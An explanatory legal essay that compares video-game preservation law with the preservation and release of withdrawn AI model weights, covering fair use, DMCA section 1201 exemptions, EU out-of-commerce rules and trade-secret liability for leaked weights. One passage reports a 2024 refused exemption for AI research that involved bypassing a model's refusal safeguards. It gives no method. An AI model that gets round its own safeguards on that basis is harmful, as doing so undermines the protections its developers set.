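A 1975 Senate committee report, written while Congress was revising the Copyright Act, said that someone may have more justification for copying a work that is out of print and unavailable through normal channels. But in *Basic Books v. Kinko's* (1991), a case about photocopied course packs, a New York judge observed that copying may hurt the owner of an out-of-print book more, because permission fees may be its only remaining income.

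A defendant could argue that *Hachette* does not cover a game nobody sells, because all 127 books in the case were on sale as e-books and the trial judge limited the order against the archive to books "available for electronic licensing". But the court's reasoning still weakens that argument. Only the market factor depends much on whether a work is on sale, and the other fair use factors favor copying a discontinued game no more than copying an available book. The Second Circuit also described an owner's right to prepare "(or not prepare)" new versions of a work, which suggests that an owner may choose not to offer a work in a particular format. Boston College's *Appeals Court Rules in Internet Archive Controlled Digital Lending Case* calls the future of large-scale digital lending under fair use "bleak".

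An earlier case more closely resembles the withdrawal of an AI model. The Worldwide Church of God stopped distributing a book by its founder after his death because its doctrines had changed and it considered some of his views racist. A breakaway church that still regarded the book as essential printed about 30,000 copies. In *Worldwide Church of God v. Philadelphia Church of God* (2000), a divided appeals court held that the copying was not fair use. The owner had deliberately kept the book off the market for years and could still stop others from distributing it. It had also talked of publishing an annotated edition, which strengthened its case on market harm.

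### Backup copies and emulators

Section 117 of the US Copyright Act lets the owner of a copy of a computer program make another copy "for archival purposes only". The owner must destroy the backup when they no longer have a right to the program, and may pass it on only with the original.

Courts have disagreed about whether section 117's allowance for backup copies covers game cartridges. In *Atari v. JS&A* (1983), a judge in Illinois ruled against a company selling a device that copied them, reasoning that cartridges, unlike disks, were not prone to the electrical and mechanical failures that Congress had in mind. In *Vault v. Quaid* (1988), an appeals court read the section more broadly and allowed backups against every kind of risk.

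Even the broader reading does not cover downloading a ROM from a stranger. Someone who never bought the game has no copy to back up. An owner who still has the cartridge might argue that downloading an identical file is no different from making one, but the website is distributing copies to the public, which section 117 does not allow. In 2000, a federal judge rejected a similar argument from MP3.com, an online service that had copied thousands of CDs and streamed them to customers who showed they already owned the discs. The judge ruled that the company's copying was not fair use.

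Emulators have done better in court because a developer can write one without including anyone else's code. In 1999 the software company Connectix released Virtual Game Station, which let people play PlayStation discs on a Macintosh. While developing it, Connectix's engineers repeatedly copied the program built into Sony's console to find out how it worked, but the finished emulator contained none of Sony's code.

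Sony lost on appeal in *Sony v. Connectix* (2000). The court held that the copying was fair use because Connectix's engineers needed it to study the console's functions, which copyright does not protect. The court accepted that Sony might sell fewer consoles, but considered the emulator a legitimate competitor. An emulator can still be illegal if it bypasses an access control, as discussed in the next section.

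Someone who shares a ROM, by contrast, passes on the art, music and code that copyright protects. In *Sega v. MAPHIA* (1996), a federal court in California rejected a fair use defence and held the operator of an online bulletin board liable for the Sega games its users exchanged. Sega was still selling games for the console involved, so the operator could not argue that the games were unavailable. Nintendo has since won judgments against ROM sites, as a later section describes.

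### Orphan and out-of-commerce works

Techdirt's *Copyright Has Been One Of Life's Certainties* describes orphan works as works still in copyright but unavailable because the publisher has closed or lost interest. The usual legal definition is narrower and covers only works whose owner nobody can identify or find. A game that Nintendo no longer sells is not an orphan work under that definition, because its owner is known and can be contacted.

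When a company closes, its copyrights normally pass to a buyer, creditors or shareholders, who may not know what they have. This can prevent a reissue even when a publisher wants to license the work. Night Dive Studios, which specialises in reissuing old games, gave up on the spy game *No One Lives Forever* after failing to get a licence from the companies that might own the rights, among them Warner Bros. and Activision.

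The United States has no general exception for orphan works. In 2008, the Senate passed a bill that would have limited what an owner could claim from someone who had first searched diligently for them, but the House did not pass it. In the United Kingdom, the Intellectual Property Office can license an orphan work for use within the country, for up to seven years at a time, after the applicant has searched for the owner.

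The European Union has gone further with works that are merely unavailable. Under Article 8 of Directive 2019/790, a work is out of commerce if people can presume in good faith, after a reasonable effort to check, that the public cannot get it through the usual commercial channels. A publicly accessible library or museum, or an archive, may put such a work online for non-commercial purposes, even if the work's owner is known. The institution normally needs a licence from a collective management organisation, which licenses works on behalf of many owners. If no sufficiently representative organisation exists for that type of work, an exception allows the use without a licence.

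Article 8 does reach software. The exception expressly covers rights under the EU's Software Directive, and the preamble lists software among the works that institutions should be able to use. In practice, several conditions limit its value for games:

- The institution must have the work permanently in its collection, so a fan site does not qualify.
- The institution must publish details of the work on an EU portal at least six months before putting it online.
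- The owner can opt out at any time, including after the work has gone online.
- The rules generally exclude sets of works that come mostly from outside the EU, which rules out many American and Japanese games.
- A work still on sale in another version, such as a later edition, is not out of commerce.

For a legislator, Article 8 is a more useful precedent than the practices of ROM sites. It allows copying because a work is unavailable, without treating the work as abandoned, and it lets the owner veto the copying.

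### Which arguments would help someone who has withdrawn weights

If copyright covers weights, waiting for it to expire is even less realistic than it is for games. US law treats a work as published when its owner distributes copies to the public or offers to. The developer of a hosted model does neither, so the 120-year term would apply. Weights that a company finished in 2024 and never released would stay in copyright until the end of 2144, compared with 2119 if it had published them that year.

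A retirement notice only announces the end of a service, so it does not amount to abandonment of copyright. Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of its released models and hopes to offer them again, which is evidence against abandonment. A developer willing to sign a declaration like the one for the book printed in Hong Kong could simply publish the weights under an open licence instead. If a developer released an open-weight model without a clear licence but publicly encouraged free sharing, *Micro Star* might help people who re-upload it. They could also argue that the developer had given them an implied licence.

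Fair use would depend heavily on what the person who has the weights does with them. A researcher who studies a withdrawn model for security flaws has a different purpose from the company that sold access to it, and need not give anyone else a copy. Publishing the weights so that people can keep chatting with the model serves its original purpose and makes the whole work public. Courts also allow less fair use of unpublished works. A developer that sells a successor could argue that a free copy of the old model takes customers from the new one. A developer that withdrew a model as unsafe could cite the Worldwide Church of God's victory.

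Customers of a hosted model cannot use section 117, because they never had a copy to back up. People who downloaded an open-weight model might be able to, but they would have to show that they own their copy rather than license it, and that weights count as a "computer program". US law defines a computer program as a set of instructions that a computer uses to bring about a result, and a file of learned numbers does not clearly fit that definition. *Connectix* would help a programmer who writes new software to run an old model, much as it helps the maker of an emulator, but it does not give anyone a right to copy the weights.

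A European library may have the best argument for sharing a withdrawn model, at least if the model is open-weight and its licence does not let the library share it. The preamble to Directive 2019/790 extends Article 8 to works that were never on sale, including unpublished ones. The library would still have to show that the rules cover models from outside the EU, where most of the best-known ones are made. For a hosted model, it would also need the developer to deposit a copy, and the developer could then opt out.

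## What preservation exceptions allow, and what lawmakers have refused

Many games have technical locks, and US law treats breaking a lock as a separate violation from copying the game. A library with a good fair use argument for copying an old game may still break the law by breaking its lock. Preservationists have asked the US government for exemptions from this rule for more than twenty years, with some success. In Europe, a campaign called Stop Killing Games has tried to place a legal duty on publishers instead.

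### What section 1201 forbids

Congress added section 1201 to US copyright law in 1998 as part of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA). The section generally bans people from getting past technology that "effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work (Federal Register, 2024). These access controls include the encryption on a DVD, a program's check for its original disk, and a login to the publisher's server. A copyright owner can sue for its losses or for $200 to $2,500 per act of circumvention.

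Courts have disagreed about whether section 1201 covers a person who breaks a digital lock for a lawful purpose. In *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010), a case about the online game *World of Warcraft*, the Ninth Circuit held that breaking such a lock can be illegal even if no copyright infringement follows, so an archive would be unwise to rely on fair use alone.

Section 1201's permanent exemptions include one for non-profit libraries, but it is almost useless for preservation because it lets a library break a digital lock only to decide whether to buy the work.

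Congress also set up a process for temporary exemptions. Every three years, members of the public petition the Copyright Office, and its head, the Register of Copyrights, recommends exemptions to the Librarian of Congress. Petitioners must show that the ban will more likely than not hinder lawful uses of a particular class of works over the next three years. The Register considers the works' availability to the public and to non-profit archives, the effects on their market and on teaching, research and criticism, and anything else the Librarian thinks relevant. The Register must consult the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, but does not have to follow its advice.

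An exemption covers only breaking the digital lock (Federal Register, 2018). The copying that follows must be lawful for some other reason, usually fair use. The Librarian of Congress also cannot exempt people who supply tools for breaking locks (Federal Register, *Exemption to Prohibition on Circumvention of Copyright Protection Systems for Access Control*, 2021). A library may therefore be allowed to bypass a lock while others are still forbidden to sell it the tools to do so.

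### What preservationists won between 2003 and 2021

The Librarian first exempted old games in 2003. The exemption covered programs and games in obsolete formats that would run only with their original media or hardware, such as a program that checks for its original floppy disk before it starts. A format counted as obsolete if the machine that read it was no longer made or no longer reasonably available to buy. Anyone could use the exemption until 2006, when the Librarian restricted it to libraries and archives making preservation copies. The Librarian did not renew it in 2010.

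By the time games returned to the list in 2015, the usual obstacle had become a check with the publisher's server to confirm that the player had a genuine copy. When the publisher turned off the server, the game stopped working, even if the entire program was on the player's machine. The 2015 exemption let owners get such games running again for their own use, and let libraries, archives and museums preserve them.

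Institutions could not distribute their copies of games or make them accessible outside their own buildings, a condition the Register took from section 108 of the Copyright Act, which governs when libraries may copy works. She also declined to cover exhibitions of playable games, calling them "a markedly different activity" from preservation or study in an archive.

Games that run largely on a publisher's server raised a harder problem, because bypassing a licence check does not bring back an online world whose characters and events were on that server. IPWatchdog's *Video Game Companies Seek DMCA Exemption for Online Video Game Preservation* (2018) reproduces a request to let museums, libraries and archives run replacement servers for these games. The request described the games as turning into "digital dust". Despite the article's title, it came from preservationists led by a games museum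 in Oakland, California.

In 2018 the Librarian of Congress granted part of the request, allowing an institution to restore an online game on its premises if it had lawfully obtained both the server program and the player's program. Publishers seldom let anyone else have the server program, so a museum usually needs the publisher's help. The Librarian refused to extend the exemption to "affiliate archivists", outsiders who would have worked on the games for an institution.

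Two other exemptions date from the same year. One covers games that never needed a server but are no longer reasonably available to buy. The other covers non-game software on similar terms.

In 2021 the Software Preservation Network and the Library Copyright Alliance, which represent institutions that collect software and books, asked the Register to let researchers use games and other software remotely. She agreed for other software, because the market for programs that were no longer sold was "limited" and the proposal had met little opposition. She refused for games, which people still pay to play even when they are old, because she saw a "heightened risk of market harm".

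### Who may copy what today

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Exemptions to prohibition against circumvention* contains the rules in force. The Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), the Register's most recent full report, explains most of the conditions.

| Work | Who may bypass the lock | Where people may use the result |
|---|---|---|
| Game whose authentication server has shut down | A person who lawfully acquired the complete game | On their own computer or console, or several connected locally |
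| Game whose authentication server has shut down | An eligible library, archive or museum | On its premises |
| Game that never needed a server and is no longer reasonably available to buy | An eligible library, archive or museum | On its premises |
| Other software that is no longer reasonably available to buy | An eligible library, archive or museum | On its premises, or remotely for a limited time |

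For an individual player, a game counts as "complete" if it runs without any copyrighted content from the publisher's server. A player may not use the exemption to rebuild an online world from material that only the server held. Institutions, but not individual players, may also bypass a games console's built-in software if preservation requires it.

To be eligible, an institution must have a public service mission and open its collections to the public or routinely make them available to outside researchers. It needs reasonable digital security and trained staff or volunteers who provide the services of a library, archive or museum. Everything in its collections must be lawfully acquired or licensed, and it may not do preservation work for commercial advantage. A small museum run by volunteers could meet these conditions, but an abandonware site almost certainly could not, because most of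 its copies are unlicensed.

For remote use of other software, the institution must also have no notice that the person wants it for anything except private study, scholarship or research. It can allow only as many simultaneous users as it owns copies. A library with three lawful copies of an old word processor can let three people use it remotely at once, but it can't buy one copy and make two more to reach that number.

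### The 2024 refusal of remote access to games

The same two organisations tried again in the 2024 cycle. They wanted libraries to be able to show rare games to historians online, because each may be in only a few collections and historians often have to travel to see them. The Video Game History Foundation, a non-profit that preserves games and documents about them, had supported the effort for three years, according to its *Statement on the DMCA 2024 triennial review ruling* (2024).

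This time the petitioners offered more safeguards. A staff member would review each applicant and decide whether their interest was scholarship, teaching or research. Access would be temporary and subject to restrictions "appropriate to the nature of the use and the material", and the library would tell users that the game was under copyright.

Their main evidence of need was a 2023 study Phil Salvador wrote for the foundation, *Survey of the Video Game Reissue Market in the United States*. Salvador checked whether a random sample of 1,500 games published in the US before 2010 were still on sale in some form. Only 13% were, with a margin of error of about two percentage points. This is the source of the often-quoted figure that 87% of older games are out of print. Salvador also examined the catalogues of particular machines, bringing the total to more than 4,000 games. About 12% of PlayStation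 2 games were still on sale, compared with less than 6% for the Game Boy and less than 5% for the Commodore 64, a 1980s home computer.

The 87% figure is sound, but people often misread it. A game counted as "out of print" may still be available second-hand or in a library, since the study doesn't count those copies as being on sale. The study also gives every title equal weight, so a forgotten golf game counts as much as *Super Mario Bros.* The share of old games that people want to play but cannot buy is therefore probably lower than 87%. The unweighted figure is the relevant one for historians, who may need the forgotten games too.

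The Entertainment Software Association (ESA), which represents large game publishers, opposed the request. infoDOCKET's *U.S. Copyright Office Rejects DMCA Exemption to Support Game Preservation* (2024) links to press coverage of the objection that libraries would end up running an "online arcade". The ESA argued that people would use remote access to play for fun, which would damage a growing market in re-released classics. It pointed to public comments from supporters of the petition, one of whom wanted old games to be "always accessible to the public". It also relied on the ruling that the Internet Archive's book lending was not fair use.

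The Entertainment Software Association called the safeguards "illusory" because the petitioners had left the details to each library. At the hearing, its lawyer acknowledged that its members would not support remote access under any combination of limits.

The Register recommended refusal in October 2024, and the Librarian followed her advice. The Register found that the petitioners had not shown that remote access was likely to be fair use. Preservation, research and teaching normally favour fair use, but access outside the building made it more likely that people would play the games for entertainment, which is what they were made for. Games are also more expressive than most software, which weakened the case. Copying a whole game did not necessarily count against the libraries, since a researcher may need all of it.

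Most of the dispute was about the market. The petitioners conceded that some reissues had a "healthy" market, and the Register thought the petitioners' safeguards were too vague to protect it. The Register also found their evidence about emulators inconsistent, because they had argued both that an emulated game was faithful enough for research and that it lacked the features that would make people want to play it for pleasure. Witnesses also disagreed about whether a user's computer would receive a copy of the game or only pictures and sound from a library's server.

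Substantial evidence also supported the petition. NTIA thought the new safeguards answered the Register's earlier concerns. Antstream and Limited Run Games, which sell re-released games and might be expected to fear competition from libraries, backed the petition. They said that commercial and logistical problems, not scholars' access to the originals, held back reissues.

The proposed exemption would also have applied only to games that were no longer reasonably available to buy, so most of the possible harm was to future reissues. The ESA showed that old games sell. The Register cited no case in which a library's researchers had reduced those sales, but she did not need to, because the petitioners had the burden of proof.

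The Register decided only that the petitioners had not proved their case on the evidence they submitted. That is a weaker finding than some accounts suggest, including the *ESA Statement on the U.S. Copyright Office’s Triennial Rulemaking on Section 1201* (2024), which said the decision "confirms that the current level of video game preservation is appropriate". A petition that wrote the identity checks and technical limits into the exemption itself would answer several of her objections, though probably not those of the ESA.

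Another petitioner in that cycle, Ken Austin, asked to let owners bypass locks that no longer worked on modern versions of Windows. He named only one affected game, and nobody submitted initial evidence to support him. The Register turned him down for lack of evidence but said she was open to a better-documented request.

### The 2024 refusal of an exemption for AI research

In 2024, the Register also considered a proposed exemption for what IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) calls "trustworthiness" research on AI systems. Researchers wanted to test generative models for bias and other harmful behaviour without risking a lawsuit under section 1201. Some tests involved getting round the safeguards that make a model refuse certain requests.

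The Librarian denied the exemption on the Register's advice, partly because the researchers probably did not need it. The Register doubted that bypassing a chatbot's safeguards would count as circumvention under section 1201, because they affect what the model writes for people who already have access to it, rather than keeping people from accessing a work.

She traced most of the researchers' difficulties to other causes. The models they wanted to study ran on the developers' servers, and the developers could suspend the researchers' accounts for breaking the terms of service. A DMCA exemption would not have changed this, because it does not require a company to keep a customer or to give the customer a copy of the model.

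If safeguards are not access controls, as the Register found, a developer has little basis for a section 1201 claim against a researcher who tests them. But the Register was advising the Librarian, and a court could disagree. Even if her view holds, contract law, computer crime law and any law against the resulting output would still apply.

The petitioners asked to do research on systems still in service, and none asked for permission to publish a model. The refusal of their request is therefore weak evidence of how a request to release withdrawn models would be decided.

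### The 2027 cycle

The next set of exemptions will run from October 2027 to October 2030. Petitions were due in August 2026. The U.S. Copyright Office received 43 petitions to renew existing exemptions, according to its *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026). In a notice published on 28 October 2026, the office said the Register intended to recommend renewing all of them except the one for repairing medical devices, which faced serious opposition and will go through the full process.

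The U.S. Copyright Office's *Petitions to Renew Prior Exemptions* (2026) lists both preservation exemptions, for games and for other software, as open to renewal. Both should therefore continue on their present terms. Renewal cannot widen an exemption, so the ban on remote access to games would also continue.

One petition to renew the exemption for individual players came from Dan Elkins, who had bought four copies of the strategy game *Warcraft III*. Its publisher, Blizzard, later replaced the game's original online service. In *Petition to Renew a Current Exemption Under 17 U.S.C. § 1201*, Elkins (2026) asked the office to keep the rule that lets owners play on several locally connected computers. He wanted to keep using games he had paid for and did not ask to share them with anyone else.

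*The Copyright Office Renewed Every Repair Exemption but One* (Gayed, 2026) reports that the office received 25 petitions for new or wider exemptions and grouped the proposals into ten classes. Two concern video games. Others cover captioning, playing discs, repair, and removing software that tracks what people watch on smart televisions. Gayed mentions no class for researching or releasing AI models.

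The notice mentions AI in connection with an exemption that the office plans to renew, which lets researchers at non-profit universities bypass locks on books and films to analyse them by computer. In response to a publishers' association, the office confirmed that researchers may do this to compile data for training AI models. The exemption applies to the material used to train a model and gives nobody a right to the model's weights.

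Another of the ten classes includes a case much like abandonware. When the anime service Funimation closed in 2024, people who had bought its discs lost the digital copies that came with them. Van der Sar, in *Funimation Shutdown Fuels Push for DMCA Exemption to Legally Rip Anime Content*, describes a petition by Jayden Milne to let those buyers make one replacement copy from the disc. The copy could be no higher in quality than the one they were promised, and they would have to destroy it if they sold the disc. Even with these limits, the petition may fail, because the Register has repeatedly refused to let people convert discs they own into other formats.

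Supporters of the new proposals have until 7 December 2026 to submit evidence. Opponents then have until 22 February 2027, replies are due on 22 March, and hearings will follow in the spring. An archivist who wants to influence the two game classes should check their exact wording in the notice, since the Register rejects late requests. In 2024 she refused to consider one that first appeared in a footnote to the petitioners' reply.

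### Stop Killing Games

Exemptions from section 1201 let people repair a game after its publisher has disabled it, but the Stop Killing Games campaign wants publishers to leave games in working order. Ross Scott, who makes videos about games, started the campaign in 2024 after Ubisoft shut down the servers of *The Crew*. This racing game needed a connection to Ubisoft even when people played alone, so the shutdown made it unplayable for everyone who had bought it.

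The campaign's main effort was *Stop Destroying Videogames*, a European Citizens' Initiative, which is a formal petition to the European Commission. It asked for a law requiring publishers that sell games in the EU to leave them playable when support ends. Publishers could comply without running servers forever, either by releasing a final update that removed the need for a server or by giving players a way to run their own. The initiative stated that it did not seek ownership of the games or any intellectual property in them.

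Publishers replied that some games are online by design and would be expensive to rebuild. They also warned that they could not protect players' data or remove illegal content on servers run by other people. A publisher may have licensed parts of its server software from other companies and have no right to hand them over. These objections are strongest for games already on sale. The campaign answered that a studio that knew about the duty from the start could design for it.

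National authorities verified 1,294,188 signatures, above the required one million. Reaching that threshold obliges the Commission to consider an initiative and reply, but not to propose a law. In June 2026 the Commission declined to propose one, citing publishers' intellectual property rights. The campaign has since tried to get its rule adopted through the Digital Fairness Act, a planned EU law on online consumer protection. A British petition with the same aim gathered almost 190,000 signatures and was debated in Parliament in November 2025, but the government said it had no plans to change consumer law.

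Lawmakers in the United States have mostly focused on making sellers honest about what customers are buying. Since January 2025, California has restricted sellers from using words such as "buy" for digital goods they can later take away, unless they make clear that the customer is getting only a licence. Publishers can still shut games down under this law. A 2026 California bill, the Protect Our Games Act, went further and proposed that publishers closing a game offer buyers either a version that still works or a refund.

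Stop Killing Games is an imperfect precedent for releasing an AI model, though campaigners might prefer it to abandonware because it deals with products that stop working when a company turns off a server. Its argument depends on a sale. People paid once for *The Crew* and expected to keep it, whereas ChatGPT subscribers pay by the month for a service whose models change. The remedy would also require an AI developer to give up more. A publisher can often let a game run without its server and still keep the copyright and the right to sell sequels. For a hosted model, the equivalent would be to give every customer the weights, which are nearly the whole product.

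The Commission refused to impose the smaller burden on game publishers, so legislators should expect at least as much resistance to the larger one.

### How these rules apply to someone who has weights

Section 1201 is seldom the main obstacle for a person who already has a model's weights. Most open-weight models are ordinary files with no lock to circumvent, so the person needs no exemption. Whether they may share the files depends on the licence and on the laws covered in the next section. Leaked weights that circulate without encryption also require no exemption, but publishing them may still be unlawful.

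The preservation exemptions could matter for a model that a company sold in locked form, for example inside a phone or a program installed on people's computers. If the company later withdrew the model, a library that had bought a copy might use the exemption for software other than games. The library would have to argue that weights count as part of a computer program, and it is uncertain whether they do. If it succeeded, it could study the model on its premises and give remote access to one researcher for each copy it owned.

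Customers of a hosted model have no such copy. Breaking into a developer's servers to get one would probably violate section 1201 if copyright covers the weights, and would be a crime under other laws even if it doesn't. No exemption allows anything like it. The 2018 rule for online games is a better comparison because it lets a museum run a game's server program only if the museum obtained the program lawfully. A museum of AI would likewise need a developer to deposit the weights, and could then offer controlled access to them.

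Every US preservation exemption now in force requires a lawfully acquired copy and limits who may use it. Players can restore their own games for personal use, and institutions can preserve works for visitors or, with software other than games, for a few remote researchers. None of these exemptions lets anyone put a work online for the public to download. The European rule on out-of-commerce works does allow works to be put online, but only by institutions that have them in their collections, and the owner can opt out.

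A law on withdrawn AI systems based on these exemptions would create a research archive. It would not let everyone download retired models, and the Copyright Office has refused that kind of access even for thirty-year-old games.

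## Which laws protect model weights

Copyright clearly covers most ROMs, because a ROM copies a game that people wrote. Nobody writes a model's weights, so US copyright may not cover them. If a hosted model's weights leaked, its developer would probably rely first on trade secret law. That law treats the person who takes the files severely, but it may not apply to people who download them after they have spread. Contracts, computer crime laws, export controls and AI safety laws add duties. Musicians, writers and photographers may also have claims over a model trained on their work.

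### Whether weights have an author

*The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2024) argues that US copyright probably does not cover model weights, mainly because they have no human author. Training software sets billions of weights automatically, starting from random numbers. Engineers choose the data and the training method, but not the value of any particular weight.

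The U.S. Copyright Office refuses to register work that a machine produced without creative input from a person. In its 2023 guidance, it compared someone who prompts an image generator to a client who tells an artist what to depict but leaves the artist to decide how. Henderson and Lemley think a company that trains a model has no more control over individual weights than a user has over the details of a generated picture, and perhaps less.

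The computer scientist Stephen Thaler tried to register the copyright in a picture and named the machine that generated it as the author. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, a federal appeals court ruled against him on 18 March 2025, holding that an author must be human (Daily Journal, *Courts grapple with copyright limits as AI training lawsuits surge*, 2025). The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2026 (Mills, *AI Copyright Law Shifts With Rulings and Settlements*, 2026).

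The ruling leaves room for developers to claim copyright in model weights. Thaler had named the machine as the sole author, and the court refused to consider his late argument that he was the author because he had built and used it. An AI company would name its own researchers, whose work belongs to the company as "work made for hire". It would then have to show that their choices amount to authorship, a question *Thaler* did not decide.

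*Training Foundation Models as Data Compression* (2024) treats the copyright status of model weights as an open question. A developer claiming copyright could compare training to photography. In 1884 the Supreme Court upheld the copyright in a portrait of Oscar Wilde because the photographer had arranged the pose, clothes and lighting, even though a camera made the image. The Copyright Office has also registered an AI-generated picture, *A Single Piece of American Cheese*, after the applicant showed how he had controlled the placement of each element.

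In both examples, a person could see how their choices affected the finished work. Wilde's photographer knew roughly how the portrait would look, but nobody who assembles trillions of words of training data can predict a single weight. Developers shape how a model behaves, sometimes in detail, but copyright would have to cover the numbers in the file. A company that wrote thousands of sample conversations for training has a much better claim to the conversations than to the weights.

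### Whether weights are too functional

Henderson and Lemley also object that US copyright excludes any "process, system, method of operation", however it is recorded. Weights are in effect a formula for turning inputs into outputs, so a court might treat them as purely functional.

A developer would answer that object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs, is functional too. Courts have protected it since the early 1980s even though people cannot easily read it. Someone who copies a model's weights takes the entire file, whereas most of the cases that allowed copying of functional software involved only parts of a program, such as its interface.

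Henderson and Lemley reply that object code translates source code that a programmer wrote, while weights do not translate anything a person wrote. This is a good answer, but it depends on the authorship argument. A judge who accepted the researchers as authors might well give weights the same protection as object code.

The developer could also try to claim copyright in the training data as a compilation. US law protects a compilation only if someone selected or arranged its contents creatively, but most developers scrape what they can find and filter it automatically. They also seldom own the contents. The claim would also be awkward for a company arguing in another case that its model does not store the books it was trained on.

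Copyright probably covers the program that runs the weights. This gives the developer little control over the weights themselves, because other programmers can write a replacement program, and have already done so for most open-weight models.

### Copyright and database rights outside the United States

British law may give developers more protection. For some computer-generated works that have no human author, section 9(3) of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 treats the person who made "the arrangements necessary" for the work as its author, and the copyright lasts 50 years. A company that paid for a model's training fits this description well, but it would still have to show that a file of weights is an original literary work. The UK government has also considered repealing the provision.

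EU copyright law protects a work only if it is its author's own intellectual creation, so developers face much the same difficulty there as in the United States. No court in Britain, the EU or the United States appears to have decided whether a developer owns copyright in its weights.

The EU has a separate database right, which the United States lacks. For 15 years, it protects a company that invested substantially in obtaining, checking or presenting the contents of a database. A database must consist of independent items that people can look up individually. One weight means nothing without the others, so a model fits the definition poorly.

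The database right also requires investment in collecting existing data. Money spent creating data does not count, as the EU's Court of Justice held in *British Horseracing Board v William Hill* (2004). Training creates the weights, which weakens a developer's claim over them. A developer would have a stronger claim over a carefully assembled training set, but only if it made the set and is based in the EU, which excludes many of the best-known developers.

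### What a licence is worth without copyright

Copyright gives a licence much of its force, because anyone who copies outside the licence infringes. If copyright does not cover weights, the conditions in an open-weight licence are at most contract terms, which bind only the people who agreed to them.

Meta asks people to accept its terms before they download Llama models from the official source. Someone who downloads a re-uploaded copy may not have agreed to any terms, and Henderson and Lemley point out that users regularly re-upload models with the licence changed or missing. Even if someone did agree, federal copyright law could preempt the developer's claim, because it overrides some state-law claims, including some contract claims that try to forbid copying.

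Takedown notices also depend on copyright. Meta used them against copies of the leaked LLaMA models, but Henderson and Lemley report that it gave up as the copies multiplied and people began to contest the notices. Section 1201's ban on bypassing access controls covers only copyrighted works, so it would not protect weights either.

An archive holding a restrictively licensed open-weight model could therefore argue that it needs no licence to copy the model in the United States. The argument is credible but untested, so an archive that relied on it might have to pay for the first lawsuit. The outcome could also be different for a European branch.

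### How weights qualify as a trade secret

US trade secret law does not require a human author, as Troutman (2025) notes. Protection has no fixed term and can last as long as the information stays secret.

Mondaq's *Understanding AI distillation in the trade secret context* sets out the federal test for a trade secret. The information must have independent economic value because it is secret, and its owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep it secret.

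The weights of a hosted model in service easily have that value, because a competitor who obtained them could offer the same product without paying to train it. Reasonable measures would include limiting which employees can access the files. Law360's *The Pros And Cons Of Protecting AI As Trade Secrets* (2024) also recommends agreements with outside suppliers that cover security and access. The measures need not be perfect, and a successful theft does not prove they were unreasonable.

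Once a model is retired, it is harder to tell whether its weights still have the economic value that a trade secret requires. A campaigner might argue that a company has no use for a model it has stopped selling, and could cite *Fox Sports Net North v. Minnesota Twins* (2003), in which a federal appeals court held that obsolete information has no economic value and so cannot be a trade secret.

The statute, however, counts "actual or potential" value. A rival might learn how the developer trained the old model, or build a product on it. The developer might bring it back, or sell access to a few large customers. The successor may also share parts of the old model's design. A public campaign to restore the model would help the developer in court, because people willing to pay for it show that it still has value.

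The developer's argument weakens with time. Once several open-weight models can do everything an old hosted model did, its weights would be of little use to a rival, though they might still reveal something about the company's methods. A judge would probably find enough value in the weights of a model retired this year, but might not if the model was retired ten years ago.

A publisher can forget about a game for decades and keep its copyright, but a developer that leaves old weights on an unsecured server may lose trade secret protection for them. A retirement notice does not have this effect, because it reveals nothing about the weights. Someone arguing that a model is legally abandoned should therefore look at how the company stores it.

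### Who is liable after a leak

In US law, misappropriation is the wrongful taking, use or disclosure of a trade secret. A person who steals weights commits it, and so does an employee who passes them on in breach of a duty of confidence. The developer can sue for its losses, and a court can add up to twice that amount if the misappropriation was wilful and malicious.

Theft of a trade secret can also be a crime, punishable by up to ten years in prison, or fifteen if the thief meant to benefit a foreign government. In January 2026 a jury in California convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of both offences for taking documents about the company's AI chips and data centres. Prosecutors could use the same laws against someone who stole model weights, though Ding's case did not involve weights.

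People who receive a trade secret are liable if they knew, or had reason to know, that it came from a theft or a breach of confidence. This covers a person who posts leaked weights online even if somebody else took them, and it may also cover people who helped plan the leak.

Liability becomes less certain once the files are public, because information that everyone can get is no longer secret. In *Religious Technology Center v. Lerma* (1995), a case about Scientology texts posted on the internet, a federal judge in Virginia wrote that the original poster might be liable but that a person who "merely downloads Internet information" could not be.

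A California appeals court was more cautious in *DVD Copy Control Association v. Bunner* (2004). Andrew Bunner had republished a program that revealed how the encryption on DVDs worked. The court refused to order him to stop while the case continued, because the program had already spread so widely that the secret was probably lost. But it added that a brief or obscure posting does not necessarily destroy a secret.

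Suppose a contractor copies a retired model's weights and gives them to a friend, who knows where they came from and posts them online. Both are liable under trade secret law. A stranger who downloads the files an hour later, after reading the friend's account of the theft, is at risk because the weights may still be secret and the stranger knows how they got out. Someone who finds one of hundreds of copies a year later has a good defence, even if they know the whole story, because the weights are probably no longer secret by then.

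The spread of the files makes the contractor's position worse, since the developer can now claim for the destruction of the trade secret rather than for one unauthorised copy. A campaigner may point out that downloaders of leaked models rarely face lawsuits, but this applies to people who obtained the files after they had spread, not to the contractor.

Hosting platforms may have their own defence under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects US websites from many lawsuits over what their users post, but not from intellectual property claims. Congress specified that the federal trade secret statute of 2016 does not count as intellectual property law for the purposes of other acts. In *Craft Beer Stellar v. Glassdoor* (2018), a federal court in Massachusetts relied on this to dismiss a trade secret claim against a website. Section 230 does not block federal prosecutions,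 and a platform that helps to arrange a leak could not safely rely on that protection.

The EU's 2016 directive on trade secrets uses a similar definition and also covers people who should have known the information was stolen. It exempts people who reveal wrongdoing to protect the public interest. US law protects people who disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected crime. An employee could use these rules to expose a dangerous model, but would struggle to show that they needed to give the entire model to the public.

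Trade secret law also does not stop anyone from recreating a product by lawful means. A person could train a new model to imitate a withdrawn model's saved answers, a technique called distillation. Lawyers disagree about whether distillation can be misappropriation. Even where it is lawful, it produces a similar model and does not recover the original weights.

### Contracts and computer intrusion

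Employees, contractors, cloud companies and early customers normally agree by contract to keep a developer's files confidential. The developer can sue any of them for breaking that agreement, even if a court decides the weights were never a trade secret. The developer cannot enforce the contract against strangers who later download the files.

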